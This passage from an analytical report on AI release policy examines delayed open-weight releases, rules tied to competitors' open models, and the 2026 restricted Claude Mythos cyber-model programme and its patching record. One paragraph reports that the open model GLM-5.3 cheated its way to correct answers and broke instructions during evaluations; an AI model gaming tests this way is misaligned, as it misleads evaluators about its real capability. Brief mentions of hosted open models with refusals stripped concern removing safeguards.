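| OpenAI's clause | The open model is High, but loosening probably adds risk, so vetting stays | Marlow may open the hosted service, with public notice, if overall risk does not meaningfully rise |
| Google DeepMind's security rule | Capabilities still differ, so nothing changes | Marlow may protect its weights less strictly |
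| Meta's 2026 framework | Marlow's model is High, so vetting stays until the filters work | Same as in March |

In September, OpenAI's clause could let Marlow end the vetting, but Marlow would still have to protect its weights from theft better than the other developer does. Marlow could not rely on the clause to publish its weights, because it would then no longer be more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind's rule would relax security for the weights but would not by itself end the vetting. Under Meta's framework, the open model would not change either restriction.

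OpenAI's clause is harder to apply in March. A manager at Marlow who wanted to open the service could truthfully report that an open model had crossed the High threshold without comparable safeguards. The decision would then depend on the assessment of overall risk. If most of the attacks that worry Marlow need a score of only 55, the open model already makes them possible, and the manager has an argument for opening the service. If they need 75, opening the service would give attackers a new capability. The High threshold doesn't distinguish between these situations, so the clause needs a test for the particular attack.

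Meta's framework leads to the more cautious decision in September, but it keeps defenders who fail Marlow's vetting locked out while attackers use the free model. OpenAI's clause seems better suited to that situation, provided the open model is easy to run. If the model needs 64 processors, casual attackers still can't use it, and Marlow should find that opening the service would raise the overall risk.

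### Checking a competitor's model

Marlow could fill in that table only because the scores were given. A real company has to determine them, and Williams and colleagues point out that the policies do not explain how.

A developer can find it hard to tell whether even its own model has passed a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 protections although it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Anthropic had the model's weights and could run its own tests. An outsider assessing a closed competing model relies on model cards, papers and press releases, which may be incomplete, use different test methods or exaggerate.

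Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. A developer may keep some confidential so that attackers cannot study them, and others are applied before release and don't show in the model's answers. Developers can also reach equivalent protection with different techniques, so a model that lacks a familiar safeguard may still be as well protected. Companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to be able to judge another company's with confidence.

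Shared tests would make it easier to compare developers' safeguards. In an example from Meta's framework, a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests on a biological-weapons benchmark, and 40% when testers use typical methods of attack. These thresholds are not demanding, and meeting them would not show that dangerous answers are rare in use. But if several developers published results on the same benchmark, there would be at least some evidence for a claim that one had weaker safeguards than another. Developers have also collaborated directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did on a safety evaluation in 2025.

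Open weights remove much of the difficulty. Marlow can download the model and test it without relying on the other developer's permission or honesty, and it hardly needs to assess refusals, since any user can remove them. Government institutes and independent researchers can repeat the tests and publish their own figures. OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" a competitor's capability is realistic for a model like GLM-5.3 but may be nearly impossible to meet for a closed model.

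Outsiders can download the open model but not Marlow's, so they can still check only one side of the comparison. A company that wants to loosen a restriction has a reason to test the open model thoroughly and its own model lazily. Suppose months of work on scaffolding raise the open model's score from 55 to 65, while a quick test of Marlow's model gives 65 instead of the 80 it could reach with the same effort. The two models then look equal, and anyone who repeats the test on the open model will confirm its 65. To catch the error, someone outside Marlow with access to both models, such as a government institute, has to test them with the same tools and budget.

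## Releasing weights after a delay

Rules that loosen restrictions once a comparable open model exists require someone to compare the two models fairly, which outsiders can rarely do when one of them is closed. A developer can avoid the comparison by promising to publish the weights after a delay.

A developer can withhold a model's weights for a fixed period, until open models catch up, or until its own tests and society's defences are ready. For the same model, these rules can lead to release dates many months apart, and under the third the weights may never be released.

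### What ends the delay

In August 2025, Elon Musk set a fixed delay for Grok 3, saying that his company xAI would open the model in about six months (Alomar, 2025, *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*). Anyone can check whether a company has met a date, and researchers can plan around it. But a date set in advance can't reflect what the developer learns in the meantime. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejects any "precommitment to release open-weight models, regardless of the risks", and asks for thorough testing and independent evaluation of models that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

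Under a catch-up delay, a developer waits to release its model's weights until other models with published weights match it. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, guidance from the University of California, Berkeley. They ask for special caution before a developer publishes a model above, at or near the frontier, which the developer may measure by other models with published weights. A model that is ahead of all of those today would therefore need less caution once better ones are published. Barrett and colleagues do not tell developers to wait until then, and a catch-up rule could not work for every developer at once because nobody would publish first.

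The guidance mainly recommends a readiness delay. The developer of a frontier model should first offer it as a closed service or through another form of controlled access. The developer should publish the weights only if no substantial risks or harms emerge over a "sufficient time period", during which testers attack the model to find its faults. Models above the frontier should get the longest and most thorough evaluation. The guidance doesn't define "sufficient", so a developer could wait either six weeks or two years and still comply.

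*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends the same order but with a stricter final requirement of confidence that the model poses minimal systemic risk. A model could cause no harm during a trial period and still not meet this requirement. Özcan and colleagues accept that the wait may be permanent, because they think a developer must never release a model that it cannot release safely.

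### What waiting can achieve

A delay can give defenders time to prepare. The developer of a hacking model can let software companies use it to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers can download it. Anthropic tried this on a large scale with Claude Mythos in 2026. A few months can be enough to write and install a software patch, but a delay that short helps much less against a biological threat, where the defence might be a new vaccine.

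Limited use also produces evidence about a model's risks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* describes a gradual release in which only a few selected customers use the hosted model at first, so a fault that appears at this stage harms fewer people. Solaiman notes that such a stage has no standard length, and that substantial research into a model's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

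A trial period without serious harm is limited evidence that the weights are safe to release. Customers of the hosted service face filters and monitoring that will not come with the weights, so a lack of harm may only show that the filters work. Serious misuse is also rare. If the hosted model led to one serious incident every two years on average, and incidents occurred at random, the chance of seeing none in six months would be e^(−0.25), or about 78%. Testing is the more informative half of Barrett and colleagues' advice because testers can remove the safeguards and look for the dangerous ability directly, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

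Waiting also postpones an irreversible step. To see when that is worthwhile, suppose publishing a model would bring a benefit of 1 unit a month until the model is obsolete in two years, but has a 10% chance of also enabling a disaster that does 100 units of harm. Suppose too that a three-month test would catch 80% of dangerous models and raise no false alarms.

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
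| Publish now | 24 − 0.1 × 100 = 14 |
| Test for three months, publish only if the model passes | 0.92 × 21 − 0.02 × 100 ≈ 17.3 |
| Wait three months, then publish whatever happens | 21 − 0.1 × 100 = 11 |

In the middle row, 0.92 is the chance that the model passes, and 0.02 is the chance that it is dangerous but still passes. Waiting is better than publishing immediately only because the developer learns something and is willing to act on it. A developer that must publish on a set date loses three months of benefits and gains nothing unless defenders use the time. In this example, defenders would have to reduce the harm from the disaster from 100 to below 70 for the fixed wait to be better than immediate release.

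### How long a delay can keep a capability back

One developer's patience achieves less if another developer publishes an equivalent model. Let D be the number of months a developer waits and L the number of months until someone else publishes an equivalent, both counted from the day the developer first offers its model. People can download the capability as soon as either happens, so

time without a downloadable version = min(D, L)

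Epoch AI's average lag for 2026, on its general index, was four months. A lag looks backward and L looks forward, so the measured figure is only a guess at L, but with L = 4 the results are:

| Delay (D) | Time without a downloadable version | Further wait after others publish |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | none |
| 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 8 months |

Lengthening the delay from three months to twelve keeps the capability out of circulation for only one more month.

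The same limit applies to the defenders' head start. Suppose a hacking model could find 100 flaws in a company's software, and the company uses early access to fix a quarter of the remaining flaws each month. After twelve months, only about 3 would be left. But if another developer published an equivalent model after four months, attackers could start searching while about 32 flaws remained.

A developer doesn't know L in advance, and using its average in the formula makes a delay look more effective than it is. If L is equally likely to be two months or six, the average is four, so a three-month delay counts in full. The true expectation is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 months, because an early rival cuts the period short but a late one cannot extend it beyond the developer's own release.

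The formula also assumes that the weights stay secret. If they leak after T months, the limit becomes min(D, L, T). Stable Diffusion's weights leaked after 12 days, and a leak that early would reduce every result in the table to 12 days.

L also depends on what the developer does. Withholding weights may slow rivals down, since they can't learn from them, but selling access to a hosted model may speed rivals up, since they can train on its answers. The formula also treats "equivalent" as a single fact, but open models trail by different amounts in different abilities, and some open models need far more hardware than others.

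The length of a delay also doesn't show how much harm each month prevents. During the delay, people can still get whatever help the hosted model's safeguards allow. After a rival publishes its weights, the developer's own may still add some risk, particularly if they are easier to run. So if the rival publishes four months into a twelve-month delay, the last eight months may do some good, though probably much less than the first four.

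### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is the classic case of a delayed release. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Solaiman describes how OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners did research. The smallest version came out on 14 February 2019, larger ones followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out on 5 November. Releasing the model in stages let OpenAI watch what people did with a weaker version before it published a stronger one, which holding back a single set of weights does not allow.

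On 22 August, before OpenAI released the full version, two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy with 1.5 billion parameters. Training it had taken about $50,000 of cloud computing. They reported that it predicted text about as well as the original on most datasets. If the copy counts as equivalent, D was 264 days and L was 189, so OpenAI withheld the full version for 75 days after people could download an equivalent.

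When OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2, it wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of the full version's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version published in August. OpenAI considered this small difference a reason to release, which is a marginal-risk argument with its own previous model as the baseline. It also wanted to help researchers learn to detect machine-written text. Its own detector recognised about 95% of the full version's output, which OpenAI thought too low to rely on alone.

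Larger language models had appeared since August, but OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete test of staged release. The test shows that a company can carry out such a schedule and learn from it, but it is poor evidence that waiting prevents harm. If the copy of GPT-2 caused no visible wave of abuse between August and November, the model may not have been dangerous enough for the schedule to matter.

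### xAI's promises

xAI first offered Grok-1 as a closed chatbot and published its weights in 2024. Barrett and colleagues count this as a staged release but do not know what safety tests xAI ran before publishing.

Musk then described a general plan to open each model once xAI had completed the next. When Grok 3 reached subscribers, Grok 2 was due to become open "shortly", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source*. Grok 3 appeared in February 2025, and xAI released the older model's weights that August under the name Grok 2.5. In a post quoted in People Matters' *Elon Musk releases Grok 2.5 openly, Grok 3 slated for 2026*, Musk called it "our best model last year" and promised to open Grok 3 in about six months.

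The six months ended in February 2026. That month someone asked Musk on X about making Grok 3 openly available, and he answered "Yes". His reply did not release the weights, though TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) described it as fulfilling the pledge. In late November, nine months after the promised date, xAI still appeared not to have published them. It had reached Grok 4.7 by then, so it had also missed Musk's plan to open each model after its successor came out.

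The public probably lost little capability because of the missed date. Grok 3 would have been a year old in February 2026, and if open models lag closed ones by four months, someone else would have published an equivalent about eight months earlier. Researchers who wanted to study Grok 3 itself lost more, because they can't learn why it behaves as it does from another company's weights. A fixed period gives them little assurance if the developer can miss the date without penalty.

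### Meta's Muse Spark

Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years before it launched Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026. Muse Spark ran Meta's own assistant, and selected partners could try it in a private preview. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) describes this access as more restrictive than rivals' paid services. Meta said only that it hoped to open future versions.

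On 10 August, Meta made a firmer promise to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) gave the timing as "the next few weeks". Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, 66 days after the promise.

Meta did not say in its announcement which version it had opened. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, concludes that it was probably version 1.2 with extra safety training, which would have lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by only one point. An image file on the announcement page has "muse-spark-1-2" in its name, which supports this. Meta had already moved on to version 1.3, and a few days before the release it had unveiled Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it kept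 closed.

If Lambert is right, Meta kept its promise, but late. The whole delay was between 66 and 190 days, because version 1.2 was on the market by 10 August and cannot be older than the first Muse Spark. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3, released on 16 July, and GLM-5.3, released on 18 August, so for at least the last 58 days of the delay people could download models that were better overall. But Muse Spark Open is far easier to run than Kimi K3, so Meta's release date mattered more to people with modest hardware than you would expect from the rankings.

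Meta said it opened the model because it wanted people to be free to run advanced models anywhere, including at home, and it presented open weights as part of how safety research advances. In an essay published with the August promise, Mark Zuckerberg had argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance to Bloomberg as reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's suggestion that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

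Meta did not explain why it waited. Its extra safety training and tests against its own framework are what a company would do during a readiness delay. But the training can't have done much to stop a determined attacker, who could undo it. The training is more useful to ordinary users, and Meta recommends that companies add their own guardrails when they build the model into a product.

### Whether the delay serves safety or sales

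A company that opens only its older models gives up little revenue. TechRadar made this point about xAI, which could keep its newest model exclusive while using the old one to earn goodwill, attract subscribers and get free work from independent developers. Nolan suggests similar motives for Meta, including regaining momentum after disappointing models, reassuring investors and gaining a political argument for government support. A company that says it delays release out of caution may therefore be doing so for commercial reasons.

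GPT-2 fits this explanation worst, because OpenAI was not selling it. Musk's plan for Grok fits it well, because a finished successor shows that the old model has lost commercial value but not whether it is safe to publish. The timing of Muse Spark Open fits either a commercial or a safety motive, because Meta had just introduced a stronger closed model and had also done more safety work on the one it opened.

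Several facts about a release don't show whether a developer delays releasing weights for safety or commercial reasons. Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a laptop, at launch. This fits either motive, because a small model is usually both less dangerous and less valuable. Publishing soon after an equivalent open model appears also fits either motive, because the open model gives both attackers and paying customers a substitute, which weakens both reasons for waiting.

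Muse Spark Open's licence is clearly commercial. According to Lambert, companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model in products. A criminal would ignore this condition, so it has little to do with preventing misuse. But the condition shows only that Meta wants to earn money from the model after release, and Meta could also have delayed the release for safety reasons.

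A better test of the developer's motive is who can get the weights during the delay. Suppose a bank with excellent security wants to run the model on its own machines and stop paying for the hosted service. The bank is unlikely to misuse the model, though giving it a copy adds some risk of theft. A developer worried mainly about misuse could agree under strict conditions, while one worried mainly about sales would refuse. Access for academic researchers is a weaker test because it costs the developer few sales. Either motive could explain Meta's past policy of giving full access to its model OPT-175B only to researchers, and only for non-commercial work, which Barrett and colleagues describe.

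The most convincing evidence would be a decision that cost the developer money. At launch, the developer would state which test results and defensive measures would end the delay. It would release the weights once those conditions were met, even if the model was still selling well. Until then it would keep them private, even if the model had become commercially worthless and releasing them would earn goodwill. Neither xAI nor Meta has yet made such a choice publicly.

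If defenders have access to the model, they can fix as many flaws during a four-month delay meant to protect sales as during one meant to improve safety. But the motive affects when the delay is likely to end. A company protecting sales has reason to release the weights once a successor is earning money, whether or not defenders have finished, and to keep withholding them after others have caught up if the old model still sells.

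## What the restricted release of Claude Mythos achieved in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. It gave the model to organisations that maintain widely used software so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. At the end of August Z.ai published the weights of a comparable model, GLM-5.3. The twenty weeks in between are the clearest real case so far of a restricted period that ended because an open model caught up, though the evidence on what the period achieved is hard to interpret.

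### The decision and its reasons

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

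Anthropic expected the advantage to be short-lived. "It will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", it wrote, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. It planned to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, rather than on a set date or when such capabilities had spread. This condition applied only to the hosted service. Anthropic never published the weights of any Mythos model, so each later change moved people between tiers of a service that Anthropic could still monitor or switch off.

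The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction the same day in a blog post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objected that restricting access concentrates power in a few Silicon Valley companies while governments underfund the work of making software harder to attack. The objection about power applies directly to Glasswing, but the one about neglected defences applies less well because Glasswing was itself an attempt to strengthen them.

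### How access changed between April and October

The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 companies access to Claude Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the security newsletter Risky Business. Risky Business found this odd because the White House had not objected to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already widely available.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the public. Until then about 200 organisations had access, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). If a student asked Fable to look for flaws in software, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead. The public therefore got most of the model's general ability, but only vetted users could use its hacking abilities. Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had written in *Project Glasswing: An initial update*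 (2026) that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

On 12 June the Commerce Department put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it, and Fortune added that it included Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer, which it could do only because it had kept the weights. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards on some security tasks. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

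The order locked out vetted defenders along with everyone else. Security leaders called on the government to lift it, arguing that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage, as iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported. The government first let Anthropic partly restore Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, ending a suspension that Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) put at 18 days. Fable 5 came back the next day. DW reported that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

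Since 6 October, Anthropic has offered vetted security professionals three access tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Glasswing's members are moving to the tier called Specialized Access. People outside these two groups use Fable.

No open model caused any of these changes. Anthropic opened the service when it thought its safeguards were ready, and the government closed it because it doubted them. During the suspension, however, people were already arguing that open models had made the question of restricting access moot. GLM-5.2's weights came out on 16 June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms had found GLM-5.2 as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. The next day Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted a warning from the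 cybersecurity agencies of five allied governments as a sign that the agencies no longer thought such abilities could be limited to well-meaning users.

That was probably two months early. CAISI put GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6. Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla had found over ten times as many flaws in one version of Firefox as it had found in an earlier version using Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2, an open model, matched some leading models at finding flaws but did not yet match the restricted Mythos Preview.

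### When GLM-5.3 caught up

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and claimed that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. Anthropic estimates that developers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so Z.ai's pause allowed time for little more than fixes that began immediately.

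The best evidence that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic, as reported in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026). *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) gives a score of 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference of six could easily be chance. Fasano and colleagues mention that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

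GLM-5.3's scores should still be read with some caution. The testing firm Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks, but *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Irregular also saw it break instructions in separate evaluations. If a model can reach a right answer by cheating, its score on such a test is weaker evidence of what it could do to a real target.

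GLM-5.3 had caught up with the model Anthropic restricted in April, so attackers could now download a model of that standard. Vetted defenders still had better tools, because the Mythos models they were using by August were ahead of GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3 is also easier to run than the largest open models. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. By October some attackers would not have needed their own hardware, because companies were hosting open models with the refusals removed (linked in the notes to Lambert's 2026 podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*).

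### What defenders fixed in the meantime

Glasswing's partners and Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic's update mostly reports discoveries and gives the number of fixes for only a few organisations. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out one release with more than five times the usual number of patches. These companies own their code and employ people to repair it, so much of what they found may have been fixed by August, but there is no total to confirm this.

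The record for open-source software is better because Anthropic publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figure for patches, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the August figures. The latest figures are on Anthropic's dashboard.

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Flaws patched |
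|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| Late August | 26,153 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 629 |

When GLM-5.3's weights appeared, open-source developers had patched about 1.6% of the flaws that Anthropic's models had flagged. That figure understates what the programme achieved, because many of the flagged flaws are minor, some are duplicates or mistakes, and Anthropic sends the most serious to developers first. Anthropic's count also misses some patches that developers release without an announcement. But developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May.

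In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found something "fishy" in how few flaws developers had patched and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic said that it normally gives developers 90 days before publishing a flaw, that most of this time remained, and that many more patches would come soon. More patches did come, but slowly, with the share of all reported flaws that developers had patched rising from 6% in May to 12% by November.

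Developers kept patching flaws at nearly the same pace, about 24 a week from late May to late August and about 21 a week from then until November. At that rate, clearing the flaws already reported would take another four years. Anthropic had identified the cause in May. Finding flaws had become easier, but people still had to check and repair them. That month, some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

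Garrity also doubts the numbers. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws in late August, but its detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Among the flaws in the ledger that the software's maintainers had also rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers agreed for only 51.3%. The headline count of 10,000 serious flaws could shrink considerably if the partners' ratings were as generous as Claude's.

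Figures in Anthropic's May update suggest that whether someone was paid to fix a flaw mattered more than which model found it. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks, over three times as many as open-source developers patched in seven months with help from Mythos. The totals aren't directly comparable, because Opus 4.7 finds less sophisticated flaws.

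### Patches that users had not yet installed

A patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing a fix can alert attackers to the flaw before the fix reaches users' computers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry of Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay in all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It failed against Google Chrome, though a better open model might succeed. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

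Firefox was among the software that benefited most from Glasswing, with 271 flaws fixed at once. Five months later, an open model could still break into it. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Months of access to a stronger model had therefore not removed every flaw in the browser that a weaker one could exploit.

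The finding also complicates the idea of a head start. When defenders fix hundreds of flaws in public code, the fixes give attackers hints about those flaws, which are harmless only if attackers can't interpret them quickly. Few attackers had the skill or tools to do so while models like Mythos Preview were restricted, but many more did after August. The early fixes had time to reach users before then. Fixes published now must reach users much faster, and both Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates. Epoch AI's researchers think even weekly updates may be too slow.

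### The October disclosures

In October developers and researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". The flaws included one in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and one in the code-hosting service GitLab. The Wall Street Journal reported that incident responders were struggling to keep up. A major theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed at the end of the month.

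A disclosure usually means that someone found a flaw and told the developer, which is what Glasswing set out to encourage. The October disclosures therefore shouldn't be counted as attacks enabled by GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for two months. Some may even come from Glasswing itself, since Anthropic and its partners hold back details for months while developers work on a fix. The wave is good evidence that AI has made flaws much easier to find, but we can learn little from it about which model found them or whether criminals found them first.

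The thefts and break-ins are closer to real harm, but they are hard to trace to a model. In August, before GLM-5.3's weights were released, Axios reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Hackers were also stealing large sums from cryptocurrency companies long before language models existed.

### Lambert's claim and its revision

In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, inferred from GLM-5.3 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview alarming, and its weights had been public for over a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert thought releasing Mythos would have led to more incidents and accelerated existing trends, but would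 not have caused a jump to a new level of danger.

Lambert was responding to some strong predictions. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had expected chaos. Anthropic had said, more mildly, that the fallout "could be severe".

By the end of October, Lambert was less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. The word understates the trouble for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period, because the whole software industry now has to change how it works, at considerable expense. Lambert also gives more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability in measured terms. But Lambert saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that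 the system was working, and a flaw is only one step towards an attack. For example, a criminal using the Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a particular website.

The revision covers what happened after the first article but leaves a weakness in the original inference. GLM-5.3 arrived after large companies had spent the twenty weeks since April repairing their products with an equally capable model. A quiet September would be expected either if Mythos had never been very dangerous or if this preparation had worked.

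The repair figures help a little in choosing between these explanations. Preparation could plausibly account for some of the calm around browsers, operating systems and cloud services, whose makers had early access and the staff to act on it. It could hardly account for much of the calm around open-source software, because developers had patched a few hundred flaws out of thousands. If attackers with GLM-5.3 left most of that software alone in September, something else was holding them back, which favours Lambert's view. The reason may only be that too little time had passed. Criminals need weeks or months to build a new tool into their operations, and their victims often take longer to notice.

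The lack of attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 is weak evidence for either side, because someone who runs a model on their own machine leaves no record with a provider. According to humanxai (2026), Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, warned in the spring that open models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months, and that ransomware gangs could then find and weaponise bugs without leaving traces for the police. His timing was about right for the capability. Since he expected such attacks to leave no traces, the lack of attributed attacks doesn't show that he was wrong about the consequences.

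### Why the case has no control

Knowing what the restriction achieved would require comparing 2026 as it happened with a 2026 in which Anthropic released the same model to everyone in April. Nothing that happened provides even a rough comparison, partly because so much of the model's ability was available elsewhere.

GPT-5.5 was on general sale in the spring, and AISI's tests suggested that it might be better than Mythos at security tasks. Some published comparisons, though, used a weaker early version of Mythos Preview. Risky Business reported that Niels Provos, a former distinguished engineer at Google, found some of the same bugs as Mythos using older commercial and open-weight models with good supporting software. If attackers could have done the same, the restriction kept less from them than Anthropic supposed. But finding a bug that someone has already announced is easier than finding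 one nobody knows about, and neither result shows that the older models could also have built the exploits. OpenAI was also giving defenders early access to its own models, so not every fix by a well-prepared company is due to Glasswing.

Several of Glasswing's partners told Anthropic that their rate of finding bugs had risen more than tenfold after they got the model. This suggests that access helped them find flaws, though the estimate is the partners' own and other things changed over the same months. It doesn't show how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have used. It also doesn't show that the restriction helped, since a public release in April would have given the same model to both defenders and attackers.

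In the spring, before most of this had happened, Lawfare published an argument that holding back Mythos or GPT-5.5 for 90 days would probably achieve less than officials hoped. Lawfare proposed that the government first collect facts such as how many unknown flaws each new model finds, how severe they are, whether companies are patching them, and what older and open models can find. Anthropic's dashboard now reports some of these facts for open-source software. Most of what Glasswing's partners did with Mythos is still not public.

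A government institute could test this more directly using Anthropic's ledger, which contains dated, tamper-evident records of flaws the company has reported. The institute could select flaws whose patches users had installed by the end of August, restore the old versions of the software, and see how many of the flaws GLM-5.3 can find and exploit without being shown the fix. Each success would be a flaw fixed during the restricted period, before attackers had the means to exploit it. The institute would need to exclude any flaws that might be described in Z.ai's training data. The restriction might have been worthwhile, even with only 421 patches, if GLM-5.3 found most of the flaws, but if it found only a handful, the twenty weeks did little to protect open-source software.

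## Review dates and restrictions that expire

Anthropic made wider access to Claude Mythos depend on the quality of its own safeguards, so the arrival of GLM-5.3 did not oblige anyone to reconsider the restriction. A rule can require reconsideration by setting review dates, naming events that trigger a review, or ending the restriction on a set date unless someone renews it.

### Who has to act

Review dates and automatic expiry differ most when people are busy, forgetful or unsure. When the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is in tests of dangerous abilities, the burden of proof determines the outcome.

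| Design | Who has to act | Who usually has to make the case | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review on a calendar | The reviewer, on the set date | Whoever wants the restriction changed | It stays |
| Review after an event | Whoever notices the event, then the reviewer | Whoever says the event has happened | It stays |
| Expiry unless renewed | Whoever wants to keep the restriction | The same party | It ends |

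The main problem with fixed review dates is delay. If an open rival is equally likely to appear on any day, a review every T months will come T/2 months late on average, or six months late for a yearly review, and testing adds more time. On Epoch AI's general index, open models trailed closed ones by about four months in 2026, so a restriction under yearly review could easily remain in force for longer after it stopped being useful than before.

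Event triggers can prompt a review much sooner than fixed dates can, but only if someone reports the event. Outsiders should be able to report it, because the company that imposed the restriction has little reason to. The trigger needs a quick first screen, such as a score on a public test, because people constantly upload modified open models and no assessor could examine each one. A missed trigger is also harder to detect than a missed review meeting.

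When a restriction expires by default, the burden of proof falls on the developer, who has most of the evidence, including the weights, test results and usage records. Without an expiry date, it falls on outsiders who want the restriction lifted but can't examine the model. If the restriction covers downloads, though, expiry also means that inconclusive evidence leads to a release nobody can undo. A rule can avoid this by setting separate defaults, so that when the evidence is inconclusive, a hosted service opens but the weights stay unpublished.

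### What recent proposals leave out

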